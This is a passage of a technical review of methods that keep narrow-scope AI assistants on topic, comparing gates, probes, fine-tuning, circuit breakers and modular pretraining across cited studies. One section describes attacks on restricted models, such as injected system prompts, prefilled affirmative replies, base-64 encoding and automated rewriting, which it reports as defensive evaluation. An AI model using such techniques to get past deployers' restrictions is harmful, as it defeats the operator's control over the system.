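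A later paper, *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026), allows a more direct comparison of synthetic and human tests. Mazza and Levi trained small models on synthetic examples of four custom policies, such as never disclosing employees' locations, then tested them on human-curated examples and new synthetic ones. The policies aren't topic restrictions, but the same question about generators applies. On a health-advice policy, their fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1-nano scored 89% on the human set and 99% on the synthetic one. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, also scored higher on the synthetic set (97%, against 85% on the human set), so the gap arose because the synthetic test was easier, not because the training and test data shared a generator.

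A shared generator should instead give the trained model a larger lead on synthetic data. This happened on one of the four policies, the one about the format of an AI agent's plans, where the trained model led GPT-4.1 by 13 points on the human set and 40 on the synthetic set. On the other three policies, its lead was slightly smaller on synthetic data. Synthetic tests therefore seem to exaggerate accuracy quite often and the benefit of training only sometimes.

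Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, built an off-topic gate for a JPMorgan chatbot that answers common questions about a cash-management product. For training, they took 250 harmless queries from production and had a language model write 250 off-topic ones. A second model tried to tell the generated queries from real ones, and the researchers added its explanations to the first model's prompt to make the next batch more realistic. The test set contained only real queries with human labels, 154 permitted and 46 off-topic.

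| Gate | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, trained | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Nomic encoder, trained | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-3-1B, untrained | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| Accepting every query | 0.77 | 0.44 |

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for permitted queries and the F1 for off-topic ones. The last row comes from simple arithmetic, not from the paper's results, and its scores match the untrained Gemma model's exactly. The two scores imply that GPT-5.2 caught about two of the 46 off-topic queries and refused about a dozen permitted ones. By the same calculation, the trained Gemma model caught about 21 off-topic queries and refused about 23 permitted ones.

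These numbers are far from 0.99. The test is small and covers one product, and another language model wrote GPT-5.2's prompt, so a careful person might have written a better one. Still, GPT-5.2 is a strong model and caught only two of 46 off-topic queries, probably because the description it received didn't match where the human annotators drew the line. If so, a more intelligent reading of that description would not have helped much. The trained model had also seen 250 real permitted queries, and may have learned things about the scope from them that nobody had written down. Lakara and colleagues found that the quality of the invented queries mattered too, as the trained gate's macro F1 was only 0.45 without the second model's feedback.

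### Asking a language model for a verdict

Commercial tools mostly use the language-model design, since a deployer can set it up by writing a paragraph. OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts* is a ready-made check for which the deployer chooses a model to classify requests, describes the business scope, and sets a confidence threshold. The sample configuration uses GPT-5, a threshold of 0.7, and a scope that begins "Customer support for our e-commerce platform" and then lists order status, returns, shipping and product questions.

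In the sample output, the check does not flag the request even though the confidence is 0.85, above the threshold. Presumably the number is the model's confidence in its verdict, whether on-topic or off-topic, and the check blocks a request only if the model calls it off-topic with at least the required confidence. An off-topic verdict at 0.6 would then let the request through. The documentation describes the number as belonging to "the prompt injection detection assessment", apparently text copied from another check, so a deployer would do well to test the behaviour before relying on it. There is also no reason to assume that a model reporting 0.7 confidence is right 70% of the time. Chua and colleagues found that their cross-encoder's predicted probabilities closely matched actual frequencies, but they tested this only on synthetic pairs.

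NVIDIA trained a model for the task by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on synthetic dialogues that stray from their assigned topic. Its input is the deployer's instructions plus the whole conversation up to the latest user message, and its output is either "on-topic" or "off-topic". Using the whole conversation is an advantage over Chua and colleagues' gates, which process one message at a time and so can't interpret a follow-up such as "And the month before?"

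A written scope can exclude requests that closely resemble permitted ones, as the worked example in NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B Topic Control* illustrates. The scope describes an investor-relations assistant that may discuss a company's published finances but must not make predictions or give investment advice. When a user asks it to speculate about what a recession would do to the business, the model classifies the request as off-topic. A gate that measured distance from permitted questions might well accept the request, because its subject is the company's finances. A single example chosen by the vendor is weak evidence. NVIDIA's test set is more demanding than most, with 100 off-topic turns that two dialogue experts wrote for banking conversations, a domain absent from the training data.

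NVIDIA has since stopped supporting the packaged version of this model, but its more general safety models use the same idea. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* describes a model half the size, trained on the same off-topic dialogues and on harmful-content data. The model justifies its verdict beforehand in one sentence, which is short enough to limit the delay. Its successor, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (June 2026), accepts a request, an optional reply and an optional policy written in the deployer's own words.

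*RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (Chithari, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that now uses the documentation of the RCSB Protein Data Bank, an archive of the three-dimensional structures of biological molecules, to answer routine questions. The archive received about 19,000 messages in 2025 from researchers submitting data. Before the assistant searches the documentation, GPT-4.1-mini classifies the message as on-topic or off-topic. The classifier permits questions about depositing structures, validation reports, archive policies, data formats and methods in structural biology, and declines sales pitches, vendor registrations, job applications and spam.

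That list of refusals seems to be based on messages the help desk has received. The gate also admits greetings, although they fall outside a strict reading of the scope. If a message passes but the documents don't contain an answer, the system prompt requires the assistant to say so and point the user to a feedback form. The gate can therefore be lenient with scientific questions at the edge of the scope. Chithari and colleagues report that internal testing went well, but they don't measure how often the gate is wrong.

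### Rules written by the deployer

Real scopes are often lists of rules, and a gate may have to check all of them. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters that take a policy and a conversation between a user and an assistant, and output a verdict on whether the assistant broke any rule. Some rules restrict topics ("Do not discuss religion"), and others concern discounts, returns or tone.

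People wrote roughly 500 of the rules, language models expanded these to 5,000, and the researchers combined them into 40,000 policies with matching conversations. Language models label a conversation more reliably against one rule than against a long list, so GPT-4o judged each conversation one rule at a time. The researchers merged its answers into a single verdict, which they trained DynaGuard to give in one step. The test set has 543 conversations built from hand-written descriptions, with rules that don't occur in the training data. Its median policy has ten rules and its longest has 91.

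The 8-billion-parameter version reached an F1 of 73.1, against 70.1 for GPT-4o mini and 60.7 for Qwen3-8B, the model it was trained from. Llama Guard 3, which Meta built for a fixed list of harms, scored 13.1 even though Hoover and colleagues rewrote the policy as a custom harm category for it. That is strong evidence against using an ordinary safety filter to enforce a scope. But an F1 of 73 is far from reliable, and it covers all the rules together, so it is weak evidence of how well the model enforces topic rules in particular. Qwen3 also became less accurate as policies grew from one rule to more than 40. A deployer with a long scope may get better verdicts by checking a few rules at a time, though this requires more calls.

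DynaGuard can write out its reasoning before the verdict, but this barely improved its F1 score, which was 72.5 without the reasoning. The explanations may be more useful for repairing a reply. When the researchers gave them to another model, Ministral-8B, and let it try again, its accuracy on an instruction-following test rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. If a message mixes a billing question with a request for code, a gate of this kind could in principle have the assistant remove only the code from its reply.

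DynaGuard performed worse than newer judges in comparisons from 2026. In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested DynaGuard on policies absent from their own training data. Their model, also called AdaGuard, can limit written reasoning to the policies for which a case is hard enough to need it.

| Judge | F1 on unseen policies | Average seconds per example |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 73.7 | 0.8 |
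| DynaGuard-8B, no reasoning | 79.6 | 2.3 |
| DynaGuard-8B, with reasoning | 79.4 | 6.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, low reasoning | 86.7 | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, high reasoning | 77.7 | 63.0 |
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 86.6 | 2.6 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on hard cases | 88.2 | 7.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B, prompted | 88.8 | 3.9 |

Gemma, a general model not trained as a judge, scored best. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard became slower and considerably worse with more reasoning. These results don't support deployers choosing the most specialised judge or the longest reasoning by default.

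But this is weak evidence about topics. Kazemi Rad and colleagues derived their policies from the categories of public safety datasets, which probably explains why Llama Guard did so much better here than on DynaGuard's test. The comparison is also not independent, since they work at Capital One, whose researchers co-wrote *DynaGuard*, and the table includes their own model. The results from Mazza and Levi and from Lakara and colleagues are not independent either, because each team tested gates it had built.

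### Reading the answer as well

A gate can also wait until the assistant has started to reply. By then the assistant has interpreted the request, and its reply often settles what an ambiguous message meant. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a child. If the reply is about operating systems, the user meant a child process (a program started by another program). Similarly, a reply that discusses consumer-protection statutes shows that a question about a late fee has turned into a legal one.

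A simple version compares the question and the answer with the deployer's documents. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes an assistant that retrieves passages relevant to each question and computes their average cosine similarity to the question. If the average is too low, it rejects the question. After writing an answer, it compares the answer with the passages in the same way. A request for a recipe would probably fail the first check, and an answer that strayed from railways would fail the second. Using documents in place of a written scope saves work, but a permitted question looks off-topic whenever the documents don't cover it.

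PROOD starts from a short description of what to reject, such as "impossible to answer". A language model writes 200 prompts that fit the description and 200 that don't, and the assistant answers them all. The system embeds each prompt and each answer, joins the two vectors into one long vector Z, and fits one bell-shaped distribution to the unwanted pairs and another to the acceptable ones. It scores a new pair by

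Λ(Z) = log [ p_unwanted(Z) / p_acceptable(Z) ].

This is a ratio of two densities, so it avoids Li and colleagues' objection to scoring by the density of permitted inputs alone. PROOD can't estimate a full covariance matrix from only 400 examples, so it keeps the variance of each dimension and the covariance between matching dimensions of the prompt and the answer, and sets all other entries to zero. When Tint tried the full matrix, which has more than eight million entries, the F1 was zero on all three test sets.

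The restricted version reached an F1 of 0.987 on questions that need tools the model lacks, such as live weather data, and 0.934 on AdvBench, a set of adversarial requests for harmful content. Gates based on cosine distance scored 0.692 and 0.731. Some of the other baseline figures can't be right. For cosine distance on AdvBench, the paper gives an FPR95 of 9.7% and an AUROC of 0.801. This FPR95 means that 95% of unwanted prompts score above 90.3% of acceptable ones. At least 0.95 × 0.903, or 86%, of the pairs of one unwanted and one acceptable prompt are therefore ranked correctly, so the AUROC must be at least 0.86. PROOD's own figures don't have this problem.

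It is also uncertain how much of the improvement comes from reading the answer, because PROOD uses a different statistical model from the methods it was compared with. The closest thing to a clean comparison involves COOD, an earlier method that scores only prompts. COOD had an F1 of 0.871 on AdvBench, and its scoring rule reached 0.922 in a version that Tint appears to have applied to prompts and answers together. The gain was about two points or less on the other two test sets.

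None of these tests involves a topic restriction. The unanswerable questions may be especially easy to detect, since a model that can't look up the weather tends to say so in its reply. An assistant that answers an off-topic request for Python code makes no such statement, although the code itself should be at least as easy to recognise.

Checks add delay, mostly for legitimate customers. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a security tool in which a language model checks both the request and the reply. A request that passes the first check needs three model calls in sequence (the request check, the answer and the reply check), while a rejected request needs only one.

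PROOD reduces the wait by recalculating its score after each token of the reply. It stops when the estimated probability that the pair is unwanted rises above 99% or falls below 1%, and it accepts the request if neither has happened after 20 tokens. The customer then receives the tokens already written, so little work is wasted. However, a billing assistant may well write "Thanks for reaching out! I'd be happy to help with your billing records today" in its first 20 tokens, before it begins the script.

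## Restricting the assistant's own model

Every gate described so far is separate from the assistant's model. A deployer can instead work on the model itself, by instructing it to decline off-topic requests, retraining it, or reading its internal activity before it answers. Yunis and colleagues compared these approaches on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

### How the methods work

The two-sentence system prompt in their experiments begins "You are an assistant who only answers requests related to Sentiment Analysis" and then tells the model to reply "I cannot answer that" to everything else. Sentiment analysis means judging whether a text is positive or negative. The other methods all keep this prompt and add something to it.

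Supervised fine-tuning continues the model's training on requests paired with the replies it should give. For a permitted request, that reply is the correct answer from the dataset. For an off-topic request, it is always "I cannot answer that." The training minimises

L = L_gen + λL_rej,

where L_gen measures how poorly the model predicts the correct answers, L_rej measures how poorly it predicts the refusals, and λ is 1, so the two count equally.

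Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gives the model two replies to each request and trains it to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. For a permitted request, the correct answer is preferred to a refusal, and for an off-topic request, the refusal is preferred. DPO therefore shows the model a wrong reply as well as the right one, whereas supervised fine-tuning shows only the right one.

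A probe leaves the model unchanged. As the model processes a request, each layer produces one vector per token. Yunis and colleagues average these vectors within each layer, scale each average to length 1, and join the averages end to end. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, the result has 131,072 numbers. A small two-layer network uses it to classify the request as accepted or rejected, and the model writes a reply only if the request is accepted. The probe is still a gate, but it uses the assistant's own processing of the request instead of a separate encoder's.

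Circuit breakers, which other researchers developed to stop harmful output, retrain the model to disrupt its own processing of unwanted requests. Let r(q) be the original model's internal vectors for request q at certain layers, and r′(q) the retrained model's vectors at the same layers. The method has one loss term for permitted requests and another for off-topic ones:

L_gen = ‖r(q) − r′(q)‖² for permitted q

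L_rej = max{0, cos(r(q), r′(q))} for off-topic q

The total loss is α(t)L_gen + β(t)L_rej, with weights that change during training. L_gen is zero if retraining hasn't moved the vectors for permitted requests. L_rej is 1 if the vectors for an off-topic request still point in their original direction, and falls to 0 once they are at right angles to it. Suppose the original vector is (1, 0) and the retrained model produces (0.6, 0.8). For a permitted request, L_gen is 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.8, so training pulls the vector back towards (1, 0). For an off-topic request, L_rej is 0.6, so training pushes the vector further towards (0, 1).

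The later layers can't process the displaced vectors properly, so the output becomes gibberish. When the researchers asked such a model for a letter to its younger self, it repeated "words" and "TV". A deployer would have to detect this gibberish and replace it with a polite refusal. Yunis and colleagues counted a repeated pattern as a refusal, and for the other trained models they searched the first 30 characters for words such as "cannot" or "sorry". These rules agreed with human judgement on 89 of 90 outputs from circuit breakers, but the researchers had tuned the rules on those same outputs.

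Another option is to steer the model's internal activity while it runs. *Steering to Say No* (2026) applies this to models that read images as well as text, and reports that it balances refusing off-topic queries with answering permitted ones better than the methods it was tested against.

### Refusing tasks absent from the training data

Yunis and colleagues took most of their prompts from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks, and grouped them into eight categories. They added GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, and Alpaca, a set of general requests such as writing a recipe. In their main test of a broad scope, they permitted six categories: sentiment analysis, detecting toxic language, summarising, completing texts, writing stories and continuing dialogues. The refusal examples came from GSM8k and from tasks that describe a program and ask for its result.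 The model, Mistral 7B, was not trained on question answering or Alpaca in this test, so both served as unseen off-topic tasks.

| Method | Answer quality | Permitted requests refused | Familiar off-topic tasks refused | Unseen off-topic tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.25 | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.46 | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| DPO | 0.21 | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.25 | 10% | 100% | 79% |
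| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 0.46 | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | – | 19% | 100% | 91% |

The high scores on familiar tasks are unsurprising because each task in the collection has its own written instruction, so the test prompts closely resemble the training prompts. On unseen tasks, the fine-tuned model did worse than the model without fine-tuning, although both had the same system prompt. Fine-tuning had probably taught the model to refuse mathematics and programs and to answer everything else, which weakened the effect of the more general instruction in the system prompt.

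The probe refused the most unseen tasks, but it also refused almost a fifth of permitted requests. That rate has a spread of 21 percentage points, apparently across categories, so the probe may refuse some permitted tasks very often and others hardly ever. Circuit breakers refused exactly as many permitted requests as the system prompt did. This follows from their first loss term, which preserves the original model's behaviour on permitted requests, including its mistakes. Only methods with fine-tuning improved the answers, partly because they trained on the dataset's own answers, and answers that match them score higher.

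The researchers then reversed the test, permitting mathematics and program tasks and taking refusal examples from the other six categories.

| Method | Permitted requests refused | Unseen off-topic tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 16% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 0% | 52% |
| DPO | 1% | 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 16% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 26% | 64% |
| Probe | 4% | 93% |

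Here the probe looks much more usable. But the unseen results in both tests average only two categories, and one of them, Alpaca, is a poor test of the first scope because some of its general requests presumably ask for stories or summaries, which that scope permits. A perfect gate would therefore not refuse them all. The models are also old and fairly small. In the synthetic test by Chua and colleagues, GPT-4o did far better with only a system prompt, so 42% is probably too low for a current model on plainly off-topic requests.

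A more basic limitation is that these scopes are defined by task rather than subject. A telephone company wants to permit summaries of phone bills and refuse summaries of football reports, but a scope of "summarisation" permits both. The closest test to this problem permitted a single news summarisation task and treated other summarisation tasks as off-topic. Yunis and colleagues found that most of the trained methods performed adequately when the refusal examples included other kinds of summary. When the examples didn't include them, only the probe and the methods with circuit breakers did well.

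### Why the variety of refusal examples matters

In another experiment, the researchers permitted only sentiment analysis and took refusal examples from a growing number of other categories, keeping the total number of examples the same. On unseen tasks, circuit breakers did better than fine-tuning when there were few categories, but fine-tuning improved sharply as the number of categories grew and overtook them.

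The most likely reason is that narrow examples fit too many rules. If every refusal example asks for a summary, then "refuse summaries" and "refuse everything except sentiment analysis" fit the data equally well, and nothing in the fine-tuning loss favours the second. Each added category, such as stories, dialogues or fill-in-the-blank exercises, lengthens the first kind of rule but not the second. The same ambiguity helps explain fine-tuning's 28% in the broad test, where all the refusal examples involved mathematics or programs.

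Variety seems to matter more than volume, since most of the methods worked well with as few as 128 examples. The telephone company would do better to collect ten requests on each of 50 subjects than 500 requests for code. Some of those subjects should be close to billing, such as tax and consumer law. On summarisation, however, DPO was already strong with narrow refusal examples, while fine-tuning followed by circuit breakers needed varied ones.

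Circuit breakers were also hard to tune. Their results changed sharply with small changes in the number of training steps, and the best layers to target varied by model. Yunis and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning or a probe by default, unless varied refusal examples are unavailable. The probe needs a reasonably large model, as it performed poorly on the smaller versions of Llama. The internal vectors of those models may compress the relevant information too much for a small network to separate.

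### Results under attack

To test how well the restrictions withstood users trying to get round them, the researchers attacked restricted versions of Mistral 7B. The attacker could edit only the user's message. One attack added a second system prompt that permitted the forbidden task. Others placed a permitted request and its answer before the off-topic one, appended "Sure, here's a response to your request:", or encoded the message in base-64, which writes data as a string of letters and digits. The most elaborate attack, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, used another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, keeping the versions that worked best.

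The system prompt and fine-tuning both did poorly, and DPO had many failures. Circuit breakers, alone or after fine-tuning, best balanced refusing off-topic requests with accepting permitted ones. The probe also did well, and when the scope was sentiment analysis, it withstood the rewriting attack better than the other methods. But it still refused permitted requests, and it did worse on unseen tasks after an earlier permitted exchange. Its input is an average over all the tokens, so a long permitted exchange may have diluted the off-topic request that followed.

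Base-64 appeared to get past every method, but the attacker gained little because the replies were mostly invalid code or generic text such as "Hello world!" The rewriting attack was resource-intensive, so the researchers tried it on only ten prompts per category, which makes its rankings uncertain. They conclude that none of the methods came close to perfect.

Yunis and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference between methods. They compared each token's internal vectors before and after training. Fine-tuning and DPO changed only the vectors near the end of the prompt, whereas circuit breakers changed vectors throughout it. An attacker who alters the end of a message might therefore avoid the part where a fine-tuned model's refusal originates. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't test it, for example by moving the attack text to different positions.

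### A probe on exam subjects

A small experiment by Delcourt and colleagues comes closer to topic restriction because it limits the model to a set of subjects. They used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and permitted only science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Questions in the humanities, social sciences and other fields were off-topic. A refusal counted as a wrong answer, so a good restriction should leave accuracy unchanged on the permitted subjects and bring it close to zero on the rest. The off-topic columns in the table below show the mean across those three groups.

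| Method | Permitted, 3B model | Off-topic, 3B model | Permitted, 1B model | Off-topic, 1B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 51% | 64% | 38% | 49% |
| Fine-tuning | 50% | 63% | 37% | 43% |
| Prompt telling the model to refuse | 48% | 57% | 40% | 50% |
| Model asked to classify the question first | 49% | 62% | 27% | 36% |
| Probe | 44% | 2% | 20% | 1% |

The probe, a logistic regression on the model's internal activity, was the only method that stopped most off-topic answers. But it also refused about 14% of permitted questions on the larger version of Llama 3.2 and nearly half on the smaller one, assuming it was equally likely to refuse questions the model would have got right and wrong. The post calls the effect on permitted questions minimal, which is true of the larger model at most.

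Small differences in the table mean little. Asking the 3B model to classify questions first seemed to raise its accuracy in the social sciences from 59% to 65%, but that rise is noise, because a check that only withholds answers can't make the remaining ones more accurate. The probe's advantage is far too large to be explained by noise of that size. Still, exam questions from different faculties are easier to separate than a billing question and a legal question about the same bill.

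### Comparing a model with its fine-tuned copy

The probes above need off-topic examples. A deployer that has fine-tuned its assistant on permitted text can build a detector without them, according to Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*. A language model assigns a probability to any text by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. The detector's score is the ratio

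S(x) = p_base(x) / p_tuned(x),

where p_base is the probability under the original model and p_tuned the probability under the fine-tuned copy. The original model has learned from text on nearly every subject, so it stands in for the unknown distribution of off-topic requests. Like PROOD's ratio, the score therefore avoids Li and colleagues' objection to density scores.

Suppose a customer's long complaint about a bill has a probability of 10⁻⁷⁵ under the original model and 10⁻⁶⁰ under the fine-tuned one, while "Write me a poem" has probabilities of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹. The poem request looks much more typical under the fine-tuned model alone because it is shorter, so its probability is a product of fewer terms. Dividing the original model's probability by the fine-tuned model's gives 10⁻¹⁵ for the complaint and 10 for the poem request, which correctly ranks the poem request as more likely to be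 off topic.

The experiments showed the same effect. With newsgroup posts as the permitted texts and short sentences from film reviews as the off-topic ones, probability alone had an AUROC of 0.008, meaning it almost always ranked off-topic texts as more likely to be permitted, while the ratio scored 1.000. When the off-topic requests were closer to the permitted ones, the ratio from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 0.994 on ROSTD, 0.993 on SNIPS and 0.917 on CLINC150. The researchers also reran Podolskiy and colleagues' method, which trains on intent labels, and it scored 0.982 on CLINC150. They attribute its higher score there to the large number of labelled intents.

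The ratio often failed on short questions to specialised assistants. For a model fine-tuned on mathematics, it had an AUROC of 0.13 at telling competition problems from general yes-or-no questions. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues therefore had the fine-tuned model answer first and computed ratios that included the answer. The ratio for the answer given the question worked best for the mathematics model on that test, at 0.75, but scored 0.13 for a legal model on the same yes-or-no questions. The ratio for the answer alone scored 0.61 for the mathematics model and 0.89 for the legal model. It was the only one of the four variants to stay above 0.5 in every test, so it is the safest choice for a deployer with no off-topic data. However, the deployer has to generate an answer and run it through two models before refusing a question.

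### Tracking features from layer to layer

Shaheen and Mendelson propose a detector that also learns only from permitted requests but doesn't need a fine-tuned copy. The detector uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as company acquisitions or software updates. It records which features tend to follow one another as the model processes permitted text, and flags requests that produce unusual sequences.

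The detector first runs the request through the model, Gemma 2 with 2 or 9 billion parameters. At each layer ℓ, a ready-made autoencoder converts every token's vector into about 16,000 feature values, most of them zero. The detector averages each feature over the tokens and discards features that are common in all kinds of text. It then keeps the ten strongest, which form the active set A_ℓ.

Next, the detector counts transitions. C_ℓ(i, j) is the number of permitted examples in which feature i is active at layer ℓ − 1 and feature j at layer ℓ, and N_ℓ(i) is the total of those counts over all j. The estimated probability of moving from i to j is

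p_ℓ(j | i) = (C_ℓ(i, j) + α) / (N_ℓ(i) + αD),

where D is the number of features and α is a small constant that keeps unseen transitions from having a probability of zero.

For a new request, the anomaly at layer ℓ is the average of −log p_ℓ(j | i) over all pairs with i in A_{ℓ−1} and j in A_ℓ. With ten features per layer, that makes 100 pairs. The request's score S(x) is the average anomaly over all layers after the first.

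Suppose a feature for overdue payments is active in 200 of the telephone company's examples, and a feature for account balances follows it in 150 of them. Each example has ten active features at the next layer, so N is 2,000. With α = 0.01 and D = 16,000, the transition's probability is 150.01/2,160, or about 7%, and its anomaly is 2.7. If a feature for programming languages never follows the overdue payments feature in the examples, the transition between them has an anomaly of 12.3.

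If feature i never appeared in the examples, the formula gives every transition from it a probability of 1/D and an anomaly of 9.7. Oddly, this is lower than the anomaly of a transition from a familiar feature to an unfamiliar successor. Both still score far above ordinary transitions, so the effect on the results may be small.

The order of the features carries information. A simpler version that only checked whether features had occurred in permitted text had a mean AUROC of 0.845, and checking pairs from adjacent layers raised it to 0.916. Neither longer sequences nor more complex sequence models helped. On AGNews, using the strongest raw activations instead of the autoencoder's features lowered the AUROC to 0.753, although that test kept 32 values per layer instead of ten.

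Shaheen and Mendelson compared the detector with the likelihood ratio, which they recomputed with Gemma 2. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed in brackets by the FPR95, which here is the share of permitted requests refused. The AGNews row averages four tests, each of which permits one news category and treats the other three as off-topic.

| Test | Transitions, 2B | Transitions, 9B | Likelihood ratio, 2B | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
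|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far: newsgroups, with short film-review sentences off-topic | 0.978 (11%) | 0.987 (7%) | 0.999 (0.3%) | 0.998 (0.4%) |
| Far: newsgroups, with full film reviews off-topic | 0.917 (62%) | 0.954 (34%) | 0.998 (0.7%) | 0.995 (2%) |
| Near: AGNews | 0.92 (36%) | 0.85 (47%) | 0.77 (73%) | 0.75 (75%) |
| Near: ROSTD | 0.953 (18%) | 0.945 (21%) | 0.973 (17%) | 0.955 (26%) |
| Near: SNIPS | 0.970 (15%) | 0.900 (32%) | 0.975 (15%) | 0.980 (9%) |
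| Near: CLINC150 | 0.739 (83%) | 0.836 (48%) | 0.866 (56%) | 0.849 (64%) |

The detector clearly beats the likelihood ratio only on AGNews, where many of its errors are articles that could belong to either category. On the far tests, it does worse than both the likelihood ratio and the plain embedding distances that Uppaal and colleagues measured. The detector refuses 62% of newsgroup posts to catch film reviews, which is a poor result on an easy task.

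On CLINC150, the 2B version would refuse five in six permitted requests, which makes it nearly useless as a gate. Shaheen and Mendelson call the problem a "representation resolution mismatch". CLINC150's intents are narrow, while the autoencoder's features describe broader concepts, so permitted and off-topic requests activate many of the same features. The 9B version's better score fits this explanation, if larger models make finer distinctions. But the 9B version did worse than the 2B version on the other three near tests, so a larger model doesn't always help.

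The breadth of the scope may matter as much as the coarseness of the features. The detector keeps a single table of transitions for all 150 intents, which range from banking to cooking, so nearly any transition may have occurred somewhere in the permitted examples. The detector did well on ROSTD, whose requests are just as short but cover only a dozen intents. Building a separate table for each of CLINC150's ten domains would help distinguish the two explanations. The 2B result may also be unreliable, because the paper gives its average precision as 0.013, which is impossible if 18% of the requests were off-topic, as in the standard test set. That test may have used a different mix of requests, or the figure may be an error.

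The method could still be useful for a narrow scope such as billing, because named features let a deployer see why the gate blocked a customer's request. But it requires access to the model's internal activations and an autoencoder for every layer. A company that uses its assistant's model through a paid API would have to run a second, open-weight model just for the gate.

### Limiting what the model can do

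All of these methods leave the model able to answer off-topic requests. To create the adjustable limit they proposed in *No More, No Less*, Rauba and colleagues replace some of the model's weight matrices W with a product of two matrices, B and A, and use only the first g columns of B and the first g rows of A:

W(g) = B₍:,1₎A₍1,:₎ + … + B₍:,g₎A₍g,:₎

Each term adds one direction in which the layer's output can vary. With g = 1, every output lies along a single line, and at the maximum g the layer works approximately as it did originally. Cutting terms from an existing model ruins it, so the researchers fine-tune the matrices at full size and at randomly chosen smaller sizes. The deployer can then change g for each request without further training.

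Reducing g in selected layers of a model with half a billion parameters lowered its accuracy on chemistry questions, or on chemistry and biology together, with little effect on other subjects. The researchers found these layers by searching combinations of cuts. A separate experiment shows how this differs from refusal. They trained a model to judge whether brackets were balanced, then told it to write a poem about the moon instead of answering. At a high g, its answers fell to near chance, but a probe could still read the correct answer from its internal activity. At a low g, the probe failed too. This is good evidence that the model no longer did the computation at a low g, though only for a simple puzzle.

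None of these experiments tests topic restriction. A model with weakened knowledge of tax law may answer a tax question badly instead of declining it, which is worse for a deployer worried about liability. If g varies by request, something has to decide which requests need a high setting, which is the original detection problem. An assistant that handles only billing could avoid this by using one fixed setting, but that setting would have to suppress almost everything except billing, a much larger change than suppressing chemistry. Rauba and colleagues also warn that further training or adaptive prompting may recover suppressed abilities.

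A second approach separates knowledge during the model's original training. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small module to every layer for each specialised subject. When the training text is about virology, for instance, the model predicts the next word using its general weights and its virology modules, but training updates the modules more often than the general weights. Deleting a subject's modules afterwards removes most of what the model learned about that subject.

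Researchers trained a small model on children's stories with 48 labelled topics and gave four of the topics their own modules. Switching off a module left the model about as good at predicting stories on that topic as a model that had never seen such stories. They got similar results with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code in a model with 800 million parameters, and in tests of models with up to 5 billion. Further training on the removed subject restored little of the lost ability, but it easily undid a method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model. One model with four modules can run in 16 configurations, which would otherwise take 16 separate training runs.

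These results measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it refuses requests. Roland and colleagues haven't yet worked out how to train such a model to follow instructions, and Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, hasn't used the method in its production models. The design works as a denylist, because developers must choose the removable subjects before training and everything else stays in the general weights. In the 800-million-parameter model, those weights also learned from ordinary code, so even with all four modules deleted, a billing assistant built on it would need a gate to reject requests for Python.

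## Requests close to the edge of a permitted topic

A request for Python code is clearly outside a billing assistant's scope, but customers also send requests that are close to billing. "Can I deduct this invoice from my taxes?" is about tax, a neighbouring subject. "Write a 1,000-word essay about invoices" is about the permitted subject but asks for a task the deployer never meant to offer. "Why did you charge me twice? Also, write a cover letter for my job application" combines a permitted request with an off-topic one. Customers who send these requests may not be trying to get round a restriction.

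The table shows what to expect from three kinds of gate. It follows from how the gates work, not from measurements.

| Message | Distance from permitted examples | Classifier with a written scope | Check on the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax question | Likely to accept, since the wording is close to billing | Can refuse if the scope excludes tax advice | Can detect an answer about tax rules |
| Essay | May accept, since the subject matches | Can refuse if the scope lists tasks as well as subjects | Can detect an essay |
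| Double charge and cover letter | Depends on how long each part is | May detect the cover letter, but gives one verdict on both parts | Can detect the letter, but blocking the reply also blocks the billing answer |

A better detector or a clearer scope could fix the first two rows. The third needs a different kind of output.

### Messages that contain two requests

The assistant should answer the question about the charge in the last message and decline to write the cover letter. A gate that gives the whole message one score can't separate the two requests, however accurate the score is. If the gate accepts the message, the assistant also writes the letter, and if it refuses, the customer gets no help with the charge.

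Because an embedding blends the subjects of a message, the detector may miss a short request for a cover letter in a long billing complaint. If the cover letter request is long, the detector may reject the whole message, including the billing question.

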